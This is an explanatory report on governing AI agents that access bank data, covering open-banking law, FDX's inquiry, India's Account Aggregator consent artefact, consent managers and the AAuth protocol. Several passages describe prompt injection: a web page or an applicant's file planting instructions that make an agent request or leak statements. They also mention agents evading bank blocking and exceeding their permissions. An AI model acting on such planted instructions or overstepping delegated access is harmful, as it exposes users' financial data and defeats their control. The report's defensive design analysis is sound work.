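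In *Scoop*, an October report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that unvetted AI agents were getting into accounts at US banks, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those trying to contain the risk. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Neither report establishes how many customers were harmed, if any.

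Agents have made screen scraping easier. A conventional scraping script has to evade the bank's blocking and needs constant maintenance, whereas an agent can adapt when a page changes. At a webinar in July, FDX (2026) observed that tools from some major AI companies will not log in to a bank and collect transactions. Open-source tools will, and banks report that this traffic is growing and is harder to spot than scraping from large cloud services. Most North American banks also don't offer outside companies a standard way to make payments or change an account, so an agent with a bill to pay has a reason to use the website even if its operator could get the data without scraping.

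An assistant can also get access through a company already authorized to retrieve bank data. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the AI company Perplexity and Plaid, which connects applications to banks, launched AI analysis of personal finances in 17 European countries in November. Existing open banking rules allowed this. The borrower would get a consent she could inspect and cancel, but the bank's direct relationship may be with the intermediary, which must track what the assistant does with her data.

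### Where the law stands

A registered company benefits from its standing only if banks have to admit it, and that depends on the country.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to give authorised providers access to payment accounts when the customer agrees. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar schemes for other kinds of data.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives customers much the same right over payment accounts. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace many of PSD2's rules. Nolan reports that the European Commission now plans to withdraw a separate proposal that would have opened access to savings, investment, insurance and pension data.

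In the US, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the rule that would put it into practice is on hold. A court suspended the compliance dates on October 29, 2025, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *Personal financial data rights*. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that the court also barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsiders it. In August 2026, the administration was reviewing a new proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026).

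Australia's Consumer Data Right has covered banking since 2020 and relies on accrediting the companies that receive data. A 2024 law allows the government to extend it from sharing data to taking actions, such as making payments.

PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the US bureau is moving to lift the ban on banks charging outside companies for data. If banks charged for each request, an agent that checks an account often would cost more to run than a budgeting app, and logging in with a password would look cheaper than paying for access.

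Nolan fears that if access depends on commercial deals, large technology companies will have an advantage over small ones, which lack the same relationships with banks. He accepts that banks have legitimate security concerns about agents, but objects to letting them overrule a customer who has given permission. In the UK, a regulator decides which companies qualify, which partly addresses his objection. But the regulator only assesses companies that apply, and a person running open-source software at home will not apply.

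### The FDX inquiry

FDX began an inquiry in April 2026 into how its technical standards should change when AI agents take part in sharing financial data. FDX (2026) counts more than 114 million customer accounts connected through interfaces that follow those standards. The inquiry covers the applications that request data, but not the design of AI models or who is legally liable for an agent's mistakes. Leaving out liability is a large omission for a system that gets much of its safety from having someone to hold responsible.

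By July FDX had received 30 written submissions, totalling more than 500 pages, and had met dozens of other companies. According to the slides for FDX's webinar, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, respondents agreed on the problems but disagreed on the solutions. They worried about consent for agents whose purposes change, when a human should take part, and what happens to data inside AI models after a customer ends access. They also raised prompt injection, screen scraping, the move from reading data to taking actions, and how to identify agents.

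The proposed remedies include finer access controls than OAuth scopes provide and a "responsible agent operator" framework, which would extend the existing checks on companies to cover risks specific to agents. Another proposal would limit an agent's purpose and the time it has. FDX has published these as topics for discussion and has not endorsed them.

Respondents disagree most sharply over whether an agent needs its own identity signal. Some think existing arrangements are enough because an agent has no standing apart from its operator, which has already registered and signed a contract. Others want a signal that shows which agent acted or who operated it, so that companies can trace a mistake and decide who must correct it. The published summary does not include the number of respondents on each side.

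Each side has a good argument, but about a different kind of access. When a registered company's agent uses the bank's official interface, the bank knows whom to hold responsible, and a signal would mainly help the company and the bank find out which of the company's agents went wrong. When an agent logs in with a password, the bank has no registration or contract to rely on, so a reliable signal would be much more useful. But an agent that expects the bank to block it has good reason not to send one.

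A useful signal would have to cover more than the agent's name. FDX distinguishes the agent and its operator, the AI model it runs on, and the person it acts for. Vendors already sell "know your agent" products, by analogy with banks' "know your customer" checks, but these focus more on verifying the agent than on the person who authorised it. The link to that person matters most to the borrower's bank, because even a verified agent should not access her account without her authorisation.

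Someone would also have to keep the list of trusted agents. At the webinar, Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned that separate registries at each bank would scale badly and give customers a worse experience. The UK's shared register of companies avoids that problem for operators, and would be the obvious place to add information about their agents.

FDX intends to adopt other bodies' standards for agent identity and communication, and to write its own only for consent, delegation and the tracing of financial data. Under its July timetable, FDX would choose priorities and possibly produce a working draft in August and September, then begin formal standards work in October. It also promised a synthesis paper within weeks and raised the possibility of an "agent-safe" version of its interface. In the UK, Open Banking Limited has published a green paper on AI and open finance, which,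 according to FDX, explores similar questions under the FCA's oversight.

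## The signed consent artefact in India's Account Aggregator system

In India's Account Aggregator system, the consent record, called the consent artefact, records why the recipient wants the data and how long the recipient may use it. A licensed intermediary obtains the customer's approval, signs the artefact and carries the data, which it cannot read, to the recipient. In the UK, by contrast, the consent record has no field for purpose, and the bank that holds the data also keeps the record.

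### Provider, user and aggregator

A data provider holds a customer's financial information. Banks, insurers, fund managers and the network that handles India's goods and services tax can be providers. A data user receives the information, most often because the customer has applied for a loan. The Account Aggregator manages the consents and passes encrypted data from the provider to the user.

According to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, the system began with directions that the central bank issued on September 2, 2016. Before the network opened five years later, NITI Aayog made the system the financial part of a wider plan, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). NITI Aayog's *DEPA Executive Summary* (2020) gives the example of a small business that gets a cheaper loan by using invoices it has already submitted to the tax network to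 show that it can repay.

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has since replaced the 2016 directions. An aggregator may not run any other business, ask for a customer's banking passwords, or keep her financial information. Every data user must be registered with a financial regulator and answer to it. A company regulated by the Reserve Bank that joins as a data user must also join as a provider if it holds the relevant data, so a bank cannot collect its rivals' records while withholding its own.

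In the home-loan task, the company that operates the borrower's assistant is probably not a regulated financial company, so the rule on data users bars it from receiving her statements through an aggregator. The assistant can find lenders and help with the forms, but each lender has to request the statements itself.

### From linked account to delivered statement

Suppose the assistant has found a promising lender and the borrower decides to apply. Sahamati's *Consent Workflow*, from the network's industry body, and the Reserve Bank's directions together give this sequence:

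1. *Linking.* The borrower registers with an aggregator, finds her accounts through it and links the ones she may want to share.
2. *The consent request.* The lender tells the aggregator what data it wants, for what purpose and for how long.
3. *The approval.* The aggregator shows her the request in its app or on its website, and she accepts or rejects it.
4. *The signature.* If she accepts, the aggregator creates the artefact, signs it and sends it to both the lender and her bank.
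5. *The data request.* The lender asks for the statements under that artefact and encloses a fresh encryption key.
6. *The check.* The bank confirms that the consent is valid, that the request fits the dates and use it specifies, and that the aggregator is genuine.
7. *The delivery.* The bank signs and encrypts the statements and sends them to the aggregator, which verifies the lender's identity and passes them on.
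8. *The notice.* The artefact contains an address that must receive a notification every time someone uses it to access data.

ReBIT, the Reserve Bank's technology company, publishes the specifications for these exchanges. Its *Account Aggregator (AA) API* covers the consent flow, data flow and notifications. The Reserve Bank expects all the companies it regulates to follow the specifications, so a lender can write its request once and use it with every bank in the network.

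The aggregator signs the artefact and the borrower does not, so the artefact is the aggregator's statement that she approved. A bank that accepts it relies on the aggregator's login and approval screen. If she later disputes the sharing, the artefact is still better evidence than an OAuth token, because anyone who has it can check that its terms have not changed since the aggregator signed it, and because the aggregator has no loan of its own to sell her.

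Sahamati's *Consent Guidelines* list what the approval screen should show, including the accounts, the purpose, the dates and how long the lender may use the data. They also recommend a receipt after each successful transfer. The customer cannot edit the request, but the Reserve Bank of India's directions let her revoke part of a consent later. The aggregator then sends the bank a fresh artefact covering what remains.

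### How the aggregator carries data it cannot read

The lender and the bank need a shared secret key, but every message between them passes through the aggregator. They use Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret without an onlooker who sees all their messages being able to do so. *End-to-end encryption*, by Setu, a company that runs an aggregator, describes the steps.

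For each fetch, the lender picks a random secret number *a* and computes a public key *A = aG*. Here *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve called Curve25519, and *aG* means *G* added to itself *a* times under the curve's own rule for addition. The bank picks *b* and computes *B = bG*. They exchange *A* and *B* through the aggregator. The lender then multiplies the bank's public key by its own secret number, and the bank does the reverse:

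*aB = a(bG) = b(aG) = bA*

Both now have the same secret. The aggregator has seen *A*, *B* and *G*, but no publicly known method can recover *a* or *b* from them in a practical amount of time.

Each side also contributes a random 256-bit number. They combine the two numbers and mix the result with the shared secret to produce a session key. The bank encrypts the statements with this key using AES-GCM, which Sahamati's *Annexure A* lists among the network's minimum standards. This cipher also lets the lender detect tampering in transit.

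A dishonest aggregator could try replacing the lender's public key with its own, so that the bank would encrypt the statements for the aggregator. The lender's signature on the data request prevents this, provided the bank checks it. *Key Material*, from another aggregator, OneMoney, describes the lender attaching a hash of the request as well as its permanent signature. The hash alone would not prevent the replacement, because an aggregator that altered the request could compute a new hash.

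Encryption hides the contents of the statements from the aggregator, but it still knows which bank and lender are involved, for what purpose and how often. The Reserve Bank of India requires the aggregator to show customers a record of their consents and forbids it from using customer information for any other business. An intermediary that managed permissions for AI agents would also learn which tasks people delegate, even if it never saw their data.

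The aggregator normally cannot read the data it transfers, but there is an exception. Sahamati lists a "self use" consent under which the aggregator's own app analyses a customer's finances and shows her the results. To do this, software supplied by the aggregator must be able to read the data, although the directions forbid the aggregator to keep it.

### The artefact field by field

The borrower's artefact for one lender might look like this. It follows a sample that Sahamati publishes for loan applications, with an account type and a filter added from Setu's documentation:

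```json
{
  "consentStart": "2026-12-07T00:00:00Z",
  "consentExpiry": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z",
  "consentMode": "STORE",
  "fetchType": "ONETIME",
  "consentTypes": ["PROFILE", "SUMMARY", "TRANSACTIONS"],
  "fiTypes": ["DEPOSIT"],
  "DataConsumer": {"id": "lender-1", "type": "FIU"},
  "DataProvider": {"id": "her-bank", "type": "FIP"},
  "Customer": {"id": "borrower@aggregator"},
  "Purpose": {
    "code": "103",
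    "text": "To process borrower's loan application"
  },
  "FIDataRange": {
    "from": "2026-06-01T00:00:00Z",
    "to": "2026-11-30T23:59:59Z"
  },
  "DataLife": {"unit": "DAY", "value": 15},
  "Frequency": {"unit": "DAY", "value": 1},
  "DataFilter": [
    {"type": "TRANSACTIONAMOUNT", "operator": ">=", "value": "2000"}
  ],
  "consentDetailDigitalSignature": "(the aggregator's signature)"
}
```

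Setu's *The consent object* defines most of these fields. As in the UK record, the start and expiry dates limit when the lender may fetch data, and the date range limits which transactions it may fetch. The Indian artefact, however, must have an expiry date.

The mode can be view, store, query or stream. The fetch type is one-time or periodic. The frequency limits how often a periodic consent can be used, which is at most once an hour.

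Two fields describe the data. One names the kind of holding, such as bank deposits, shares or insurance policies. The other sets the level of detail: a profile (her date of birth and tax number, for example), a summary or the full list of transactions. These fields are coarser than the UK's permission codes, but the optional filter can remove payments by size, which those codes cannot do. In the example, it removes payments below 2,000 rupees, which would hide much of her daily shopping but leave her salary, her rent and any large hospital bill visible.

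The purpose has a code and a line of text. There are five codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 101 | Wealth management |
| 102 | Spending patterns, budgets and other reports |
| 103 | Aggregated statement |
| 104 | Consent to monitor accounts |
| 105 | Consent to access account data once |

A loan application comes under code 103, which describes a kind of document and doesn't mention lending, so the loan purpose has to be given in the accompanying text. The code and the text can also conflict, as in a sample request in Setu's documentation that pairs the text "Loan underwriting" with code 101, for wealth management.

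Data life is how long the lender may process what it has received, 15 days in this case. The format also accepts an unlimited data life.

Sahamati's second sample artefact, for monitoring a loan, uses the same fields to grant far more access. It lasts two years and allows five fetches a month, so a single approval covers up to 120 fetches. The stated purpose is to help collect the loan if payments are overdue, but the lender receives full transactions and does not have to ask the borrower again. The artefact differs from the one-time version in only a few values, which a borrower skimming the approval screen could miss. Periodic consent is the closest the system comes to the standing access that would be useful to an agent working while its user was away.

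### What software enforces and what it leaves to rules

The aggregator or the bank can enforce some of these limits by refusing a request, but others bind the lender only after it has the data.

| Field | Limit in the home-loan artefact | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One named lender | The aggregator checks the lender's identity |
| Expiry | December 31 | The aggregator and the bank can refuse a late request |
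| Fetch type and frequency | One fetch | They can refuse a second |
| Date range | June to November | They can refuse a request for May |
| Filter | Payments of 2,000 rupees or more | The bank can leave out smaller payments before encrypting |
| Mode | Storage allowed | The lender's compliance |
| Purpose | This loan application | The lender's compliance |
| Data life | 15 days | The lender's compliance |

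If the mode were "view" instead of "store", the lender would still receive a readable copy, and neither the bank nor the aggregator could stop the lender from keeping it. Silence Laboratories' *Open Finance and Privacy* criticises the whole design on the same grounds, arguing that consent determines who receives the data but not what the recipient does with it. The argument is correct, though the company has an interest in making it because it sells privacy technology meant to close this gap.

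The Reserve Bank of India forbids a data user to use or disclose information except as the artefact specifies. Its directions require an external audit every two years, but that audit covers the aggregator's systems, and the aggregator never knows what happened to the statements after delivery. If a lender used them to advertise insurance, its own regulator, an internal auditor or a complainant would have to catch it.

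The end of the data life also doesn't guarantee that the data is deleted. Srikanta (2025), in *Fair Use Explained*, a presentation for Sahamati, tells lenders to move data from active use to an archive once the data life ends or the purpose is complete, as their regulations require. A lender that follows this advice may still have the borrower's statements long after the 15 days, though it should no longer be using them.

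Periodic consents raise a further difficulty because some of their limits depend on events outside the artefact. A lender may use a monitoring consent only while the loan is active, and a collection consent only when a payment is more than a day overdue. Guidance in Sahamati (2024) makes the lender responsible for building these conditions into its own systems. The artefact looks valid to the aggregator whether or not the conditions are met. The borrower's instruction to pay for a valuation only if a lender requires one is a similar condition, and a bank could not check it from a permission alone either.

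### Caps for each purpose

Software cannot verify a lender's purpose, but it can use the declared purpose to limit what the lender may ask for. Sahamati publishes "fair use templates" that set the maximum for each purpose. Aggregators have checked requests against them in real time since June 1, 2025, and reject those that exceed the limits, according to Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*. Banks may run a second check if they wish. The library has 15 active templates, including these:

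| Purpose | Fetches allowed | Longest period per fetch | Longest consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a loan application | One | 14 months | 1 month |
| Assessing priority-sector loans and some housing loans | One, bank deposits only | 24 months | 1 month |
| Monitoring an active loan | 5 a month | 6 months | 5 years or the loan's term, whichever is shorter |
| Collecting an overdue loan | 1 a day, summaries only | 1 day | 8 years or the loan's term, whichever is shorter |
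| Personal finance management | 45 a month | 13 months (10 years for securities) | 1 year |

All five limit data life to one month. The length of consent differs for short-term loans, where it may run up to three months past the loan's term.

The template for collecting overdue loans allows only account summaries, so it would now block Sahamati's own monitoring sample, which includes every transaction. This benefits borrowers, because a lender checking whether an account has enough money for a missed instalment does not need to see where the customer shops.

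The period in the table limits each fetch, so a long consent can cover more in total. In Sahamati's example, a customer gives a one-year consent on November 17, 2024, with a limit of 13 months per fetch. The approval screen shows the full 25 months, from October 17, 2023 to November 17, 2025.

The companies that want the data proposed most of the caps. Councils of data users draft the templates, and a Sahamati committee approves them. Sahamati says the cap for loan applications is 14 months because lenders analyse 13 complete months and may obtain consent partway through a month. It bases the one-month limits on "market feedback" about how long assessments take. These are sensible grounds for ruling out excessive requests, but nobody appears to have tested whether lenders could decide as well with less data.

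Each consent may also have only one purpose. A lender that wants to assess an application, monitor the loan and collect overdue payments needs three artefacts, and the customer must be able to reject any of them separately. Srikanta warns lenders not to obtain consents "just in case". The single-purpose rule would be useful for AI agents, whose tasks tend to grow, because an assistant that moved on to tax planning would need a new approval.

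The rule protects people from lenders prospecting for customers, but it fits the borrower's request badly because she wants quotes from several lenders before she applies to any of them. Srikanta says that the loan-application consent is only for an application, and that lenders must not treat an offer as an application. A personal finance consent allows insights and "incidental recommendations", but nobody may use its data to offer credit. To get firm quotes based on her statements, she would have to apply to each lender and approve an artefact for each.

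Companies whose use is missing from the library can propose limits for it to Sahamati's governance forums. That may be quick enough for a new kind of insurance product, but an agent that has an unforeseen need halfway through a task cannot wait for the forums to decide.

### Use of the network, and who counts it

Sahamati announced on September 2 that the network had passed 500 million consents, in *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). It put lending through the network at 3.82 trillion rupees across 36.8 million loans in the financial year 2025–26. Those loans were 11.8% of the number made to individuals and small businesses in India. By December, the total had reached 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data shares, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). At the end of October, the network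 had 1,212 data users, 177 providers and 16 aggregators.

Those totals average about 11 data shares per consent, which suggests that periodic consents produce much of the traffic. Around the middle of 2026, the counters on Sahamati's website showed 1,970 million consents requested and 493 million fulfilled, or one in four. The rest could include refusals, abandoned applications, technical failures and requests that broke the fair-use limits. The counters do not separate these, so they cannot show how often customers read a request and decided against it.

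Nearly all of these figures come from Sahamati. The finance ministry publishes its own progress update but cites Sahamati's website as the source.

*Varta* (2026), Sahamati's January newsletter, reports that monthly data pulls fell 22.5% while the number of consents continued to grow, and credits the fair-use standards. The timing makes this plausible, since aggregators had begun enforcing the standards' frequency caps in June 2025, and such caps should reduce repeated fetches. But the newsletter does not break the fall down by purpose or name the months it compares, so there could be other causes, such as lenders fixing wasteful software. Total traffic has also risen since, from the 287 million monthly data shares given in the newsletter to 295 million by June 2026. The caps may still be working, because growth in consents could raise the total even with fewer pulls per consent.

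Sahamati also has conflicting roles. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026) made Sahamati the network's official self-regulatory body. It sets technical standards, helps resolve disputes and promotes the network. Since December 1 it has also received a share of the network's fees, which Business Standard reports are based on successful data fetches. Sahamati therefore earns more when data users fetch more, while also approving the limits on fetching.

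The fees give data users a reason to fetch less data, and customers pay nothing directly. Every data user pays the same published prices, which avoids the private deals that Nolan fears in open banking.

The Reserve Bank is also requiring aggregators to work with one another. The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026) reported in October that customers could view and share information from bank and securities accounts through their own aggregator once the change took effect. The original deadline was the end of December, but Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) later reported that it had moved to December 1. An agent helping a customer could then find all her consents in one place.

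### How far the format suits agents

For reading data, the artefact is the best of the three formats described so far, because it puts the purpose, expiry date and limit on later use into one signed record, and an outside company checks requests against caps that the requester cannot raise. The frequency field would prevent the five-minute downloads in FDX's example, since no consent allows more than one request an hour.

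The closed network also limits what prompt injection can achieve. If a web page tricked the borrower's assistant into asking for her statements to go to a fraudster, the aggregator could not send them, because the fraudster is not a registered data user. The network does not protect the statements after delivery. If the lender uses an AI agent to assess applications, instructions planted in another applicant's file could cause that agent to leak statements the lender had received legitimately.

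Like the UK record, the artefact has no field for the software that requests the data or for an assistant that helps the customer, so it would not show that such an agent existed.

The rule admitting only regulated companies is harder to judge. It has the same benefit as registration in the UK, but it also excludes most general-purpose assistants. The borrower can still view her own data in the aggregator's app and copy it to her assistant by hand. Once she does, the purpose, the data life and the ban on other uses no longer apply, so the rule may push people toward sharing data without an artefact. India's data protection law creates a similar role for other kinds of data, the registered consent manager.

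The artefact also cannot permit an action. All five purpose codes concern information, and no field holds a payee or an amount. Adding those fields would not be enough, because the Reserve Bank of India forbids aggregators from supporting customers' transactions. Paying the borrower's 5,000-rupee valuation fee would require a separate permission from a payment system, and nothing in the artefact would link that payment to the loan application.

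## Consent managers as intermediaries for people and their agents

Account Aggregators handle only financial data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates a similar intermediary, the consent manager, for all digital personal data. One company could manage a person's consents to her bank, hospital and a shopping site. In *Consent Managers under DPDPA*, Ghatlia and Jasani describe the goal as a single dashboard covering many companies, and add that its practicality is untested.

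A consent manager could also act as an intermediary between a person and her AI agents. It would record what each agent may see, and she could revoke an agent's access without the agent's cooperation. This only works if the consent manager is independent of the company running the agent, so its legal duties are important.

### What a consent manager must do

Indian consent managers differ from the similarly named "consent management platforms" behind cookie banners on European websites. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, explains that a European platform works for the website that installs it, whereas an Indian consent manager registers with a regulator and owes its duties to the individual. ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026) traces those duties to section 6(8) of the Act, which makes the manager accountable to the individual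 and requires it to act on her behalf.

The detailed duties are in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Five of them bear directly on AI agents:

- *Loyalty.* The manager must act "in a fiduciary capacity" towards the person, as a trustee does towards a beneficiary.
- *Blindness.* It must arrange the sharing so that it cannot read the data. The rules prescribe no method, so it could carry encrypted files as an aggregator does, or have one company send them straight to another.
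- *Independence.* It must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use personal data, including their promoters (the people or companies behind them) and senior managers. It also needs measures against conflicts arising from its own directors' shareholdings, jobs and business ties.
- *Records.* It must keep a record of every consent the person gave, refused or withdrew, the notices that came with the requests, and each transfer of her data. It must keep these for at least seven years and let her see them.
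- *No subcontracting.* It may not hand any of its obligations to another company.

Several requirements help enforce the independence duty. The manager must write the duty into its founding documents and needs the regulator's approval to amend it there. It must also publish the name of anyone who owns more than 2% of its shares, and it needs approval before it is transferred to a new owner.

Keeping refusals is a useful addition to the consent records described so far, because the record would show if an agent operator kept asking for a person's contacts after she had said no. The record would also include the notices, which from May 2027 must each itemise the data and specify the purpose. Unlike its UK counterpart, it would therefore preserve the reason the company gave her. She can also ask for a machine-readable copy, which an assistant could search for consents she no longer needs.

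However, the record ends when the data is delivered, so it would show that a lender received the borrower's statements but not what the lender's software did with them. A consent manager's duties also cover only personal data, so it could not authorise the 5,000-rupee valuation fee.

### Registration opens before the regulator is ready

Companies have been able to apply to become consent managers since November 13, 2026. An applicant must be incorporated in India and have adequate technical, operational and financial capacity, including a net worth of at least 2 crore (20 million) rupees, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

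Applications to register as a consent manager go to the Data Protection Board of India, which had no chairperson or members as of November 14. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reports that the government invited candidates for chairperson and four members on May 6 but had not finalised the appointments. The Board decides by a vote of its members and needs a third of them for a quorum, so without members it cannot register anyone. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, also questions whether the Board is ready.

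The delay has done the public little harm so far, because people cannot act through a consent manager until May 2027. But most of the law's other duties start on the same day. If the appointments are delayed much longer, a new Board will have to assess applicants and publish technical standards for their platforms just as it begins to police every other company that handles personal data.

### The overlap with Account Aggregators

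In the ministry's example of a consent manager's job, a customer wants to send her statement from one bank to another. She uses the manager's platform to consent and to instruct the first bank to send the file. Account Aggregators already do this. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) describes the aggregator and consent manager regimes as setting different qualifications for controlling access to the same data. The rules on consent managers do not mention aggregators, so they leave open whether an aggregator must register a second time and whether a consent manager could carry bank statements without the central bank's licence.

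The answer would matter to agent operators because a consent manager may deliver data to any company that has joined its platform, whereas an aggregator may deliver statements only to regulated financial companies. The operator of the borrower's assistant could, in principle, receive her statements this way, with a recorded purpose and a way for her to withdraw consent. That would be much safer than having her copy them by hand.

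It would also weaken the closed aggregator network's protection against fraudsters who trick an assistant into requesting statements for them. The consent manager rules set no test for companies that join a platform, so protection would depend on how carefully each manager checked those companies.

### Could an agent operator be the consent manager?

A large agent operator could set up an Indian subsidiary and easily meet the net worth requirement. Combining the roles would also be convenient, because the borrower already tells her assistant what she wants, and the same company could record her consent, show it to her and withdraw it in one conversation.

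The blindness duty, which requires that a consent manager be unable to read the data it helps to share, is the clearest obstacle to one company providing both the consent manager and the assistant. An assistant that compares home loans has to read the borrower's salary, rent and debts. If it runs on the company's servers, the company cannot do both jobs with the same data.

An assistant running entirely on her phone might avoid this problem, since the software would read the statements but the company operating it would not. Aggregators' "self use" consents already rely on a similar distinction. But the company could no longer send the statements to a more powerful model on its servers, and the consent manager rules contain no explicit exception for self use.

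Running the software locally would not remove the conflict of interest. If a lender pays the operator a commission for each new borrower, the operator profits when the user picks that lender and when she agrees to share whatever it asks for. Even without commissions, an operator that decides why and how to use her data is what the Act calls a data fiduciary. A consent manager must be independent of such companies, but this operator would be managing her consent to its own requests.

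Moving the consent business into a sister company probably would not help. The duty extends to the promoters of companies that use personal data, and Ghatlia and Jasani read the independence requirement as covering affiliated companies too.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the operators of AI assistants register as consent managers. People would benefit if their assistants owed them a duty of loyalty, and registration would impose one. An operator funded by subscriptions that takes no commissions would also have a much weaker conflict of interest. However, loyalty is hard to check when one company runs the agent, holds the data and keeps the only record of what the person allowed. If the assistant exceeds its permissions, that company holds the evidence and has the most reason to play it down. An assistant's duty of loyalty would be better placed in a separate law.

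A consent manager could not simply hire an agent operator either. According to DPDP Wiki's *First Schedule*, a compliance firm's commentary, the ban on subcontracting prevents a manager from outsourcing consent tracking to a technology vendor. Under that interpretation, a manager could perhaps use another company's AI model to explain a request in plain words, but not to record or withdraw consents.

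The manager could still run a limited assistant that reads only requests, notices and its own records. Without needing to open a statement, this assistant could flag that a lender is asking for two years of statements when six months would do, or find consents whose purpose has ended. Under the current rules, a separate company has to run the general assistant that does the borrower's work.

### Sahamati's draft framework

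In *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem*, Sahamati, the aggregators' industry body, announced a design paper from its research arm, Sahamati Labs, on how to govern AI agents that act on people's financial data. Sahamati calls the paper a draft for discussion and invites views on how agents can operate securely, transparently and in line with consumers' consent. In its July 2026 newsletter, it cites press coverage that describes the framework as founded on consent, accountability, auditability and trust.

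The announcement states these aims but gives no mechanism for achieving them. The draft deserves attention mainly because it comes from Sahamati. Aggregators already enforce Sahamati's fair-use limits, so it has a way to turn a discussion paper into a working check. Sahamati also promotes AI in the network, and Entrepreneur quotes the head of Sahamati Labs on the AI products it is building with Google Cloud.

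### The person server in AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, has published a far more detailed design, a protocol for agents called AAuth. It departs from OAuth's use of browser redirects. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) introduces a "person server", which represents a person to every agent and service, handles her consent and keeps a log. She chooses which person server to use.

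Suppose the borrower's bank supported AAuth. In the September version, with some details of the mission from June, the home-loan task would go like this:

1. *The agent's identity.* The assistant generates a signing key. The agent operator issues a token that ties this key to the assistant's identifier and can name her person server.
2. *The mission.* The assistant sends the person server a plain-language description of the task. The borrower can ask questions and have it changed before she approves it.
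3. *The person token.* The person server gives the assistant a token that tells the bank whom the assistant acts for. This token grants no access.
4. *The request.* The assistant presents the person token to the bank and asks to read her statements. The bank returns a signed description of the access required, addressed to her person server.
5. *The decision.* The assistant forwards that description and can add a reason. The person server compares the request with the mission and the log, and can put the question to her.
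6. *The auth token.* If the request is approved, the person server issues a token stating who she is and what access she consented to.
7. *The call.* The assistant signs its request to the bank and attaches the auth token. The bank checks both, applies its own rules and sends the statements directly to the assistant.
8. *The close.* When the assistant considers the task finished, it sends a summary. She can accept it, which ends the mission, or ask for more.

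A simplified mission might read:

```json
{
  "agent": "aauth:loan-helper@operator.example",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
  "approved_tools": ["web_search"],
  "description": "Find a cheaper home loan using my statements from June to November. Pay up to 5,000 rupees for a valuation if a lender requires one."
}
```

A hash of this text identifies the mission, so nobody can change the wording unnoticed. Missions are optional unless the person server requires them.

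The design links a late request to the instruction behind it, a link that Chen and colleagues found missing from OAuth. In their picnic example, a person server could show Tuesday's request alongside the task the woman set on Monday. She could also question the agent before deciding. The agent still writes the reason for its request, but she or the person server can compare that reason with a mission she approved earlier.

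The bank would know much less, because in the June version Hardt has services describe access with ordinary scopes by default, though companion specifications may replace them. The limit of 5,000 rupees would then appear in the mission but not in the token. The person server could withhold a payment token until a lender asked for a valuation, but once it issued the token, the bank would have no limit to enforce. Short token lifetimes reduce the damage, since an assistant whose token lasts an hour needs a new decision every hour.

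The log is also more reliable for auth token requests than for actions on the assistant's own machine. The assistant cannot get an auth token without asking the person server, so the server receives those requests directly. For local actions, such as writing a file, the June version provides one address where the assistant asks permission and another where it reports what it has done, but an assistant under a stranger's control could skip both.

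Banks would also depend on the person server to identify the agent. In the September version, none of the tokens the bank reads in this flow contains the assistant's identifier. The bank could distinguish an AAuth request from the borrower's own login, but if she used three assistants, it would have to ask the person server which one had read her statements. This protects her privacy but makes it somewhat harder for the bank to investigate fraud. The three-token proposal by South and colleagues instead shows the service both the user and the agent.

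AAuth has no equivalent of India's independence rule. The June version lets one company fill several roles, and the agent provider can set the person server while configuring the agent. An operator could therefore ship its assistant with its own person server preselected. The borrower could change it, but many people keep default settings, and those who did would lose the independent check.

Any person server can vouch for a person to any service without a prior agreement. A service treats an identity from a different server as a different person, so a fraudster could not impersonate the borrower just by running a server that used her name. Her bank would still have to decide which servers' statements about consent to trust. A public register like India's could help, and a registered consent manager would be a natural choice to run a person server.

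AAuth is still one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It had four modes of access in June and five by September. In *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, McGuinness warns that it may change materially before anyone standardises it.

| | Account Aggregator | Registered consent manager | AAuth person server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may run it | A company licensed by the Reserve Bank | An Indian company registered with the Data Protection Board | Anyone the person chooses, including the agent operator |
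| Who may receive data | Regulated financial companies | Any company on the platform | An agent with a token the service accepts |
| What it can read | Consents, but not the data (except for "self use") | Consents and notices, but not the data | Missions, requests and reasons; the data goes directly to the agent |
| Independence | May run no other business | Must avoid conflicts of interest | No requirement |
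| Actions such as payments | No | No | Yes, if the service supports them |
| Status in December 2026 | In use since 2021 | Open to applications; services from May 2027 | Individual draft |

### Whether the intermediary is worth its cost

The main benefit is that the consent manager is independent of the assistant, because another company runs it. If a web page hijacks the borrower's assistant, she can withdraw the assistant's access in the manager's app, and the assistant cannot hide that option or edit the manager's record. She can also compare the assistant's account of its work with that record.

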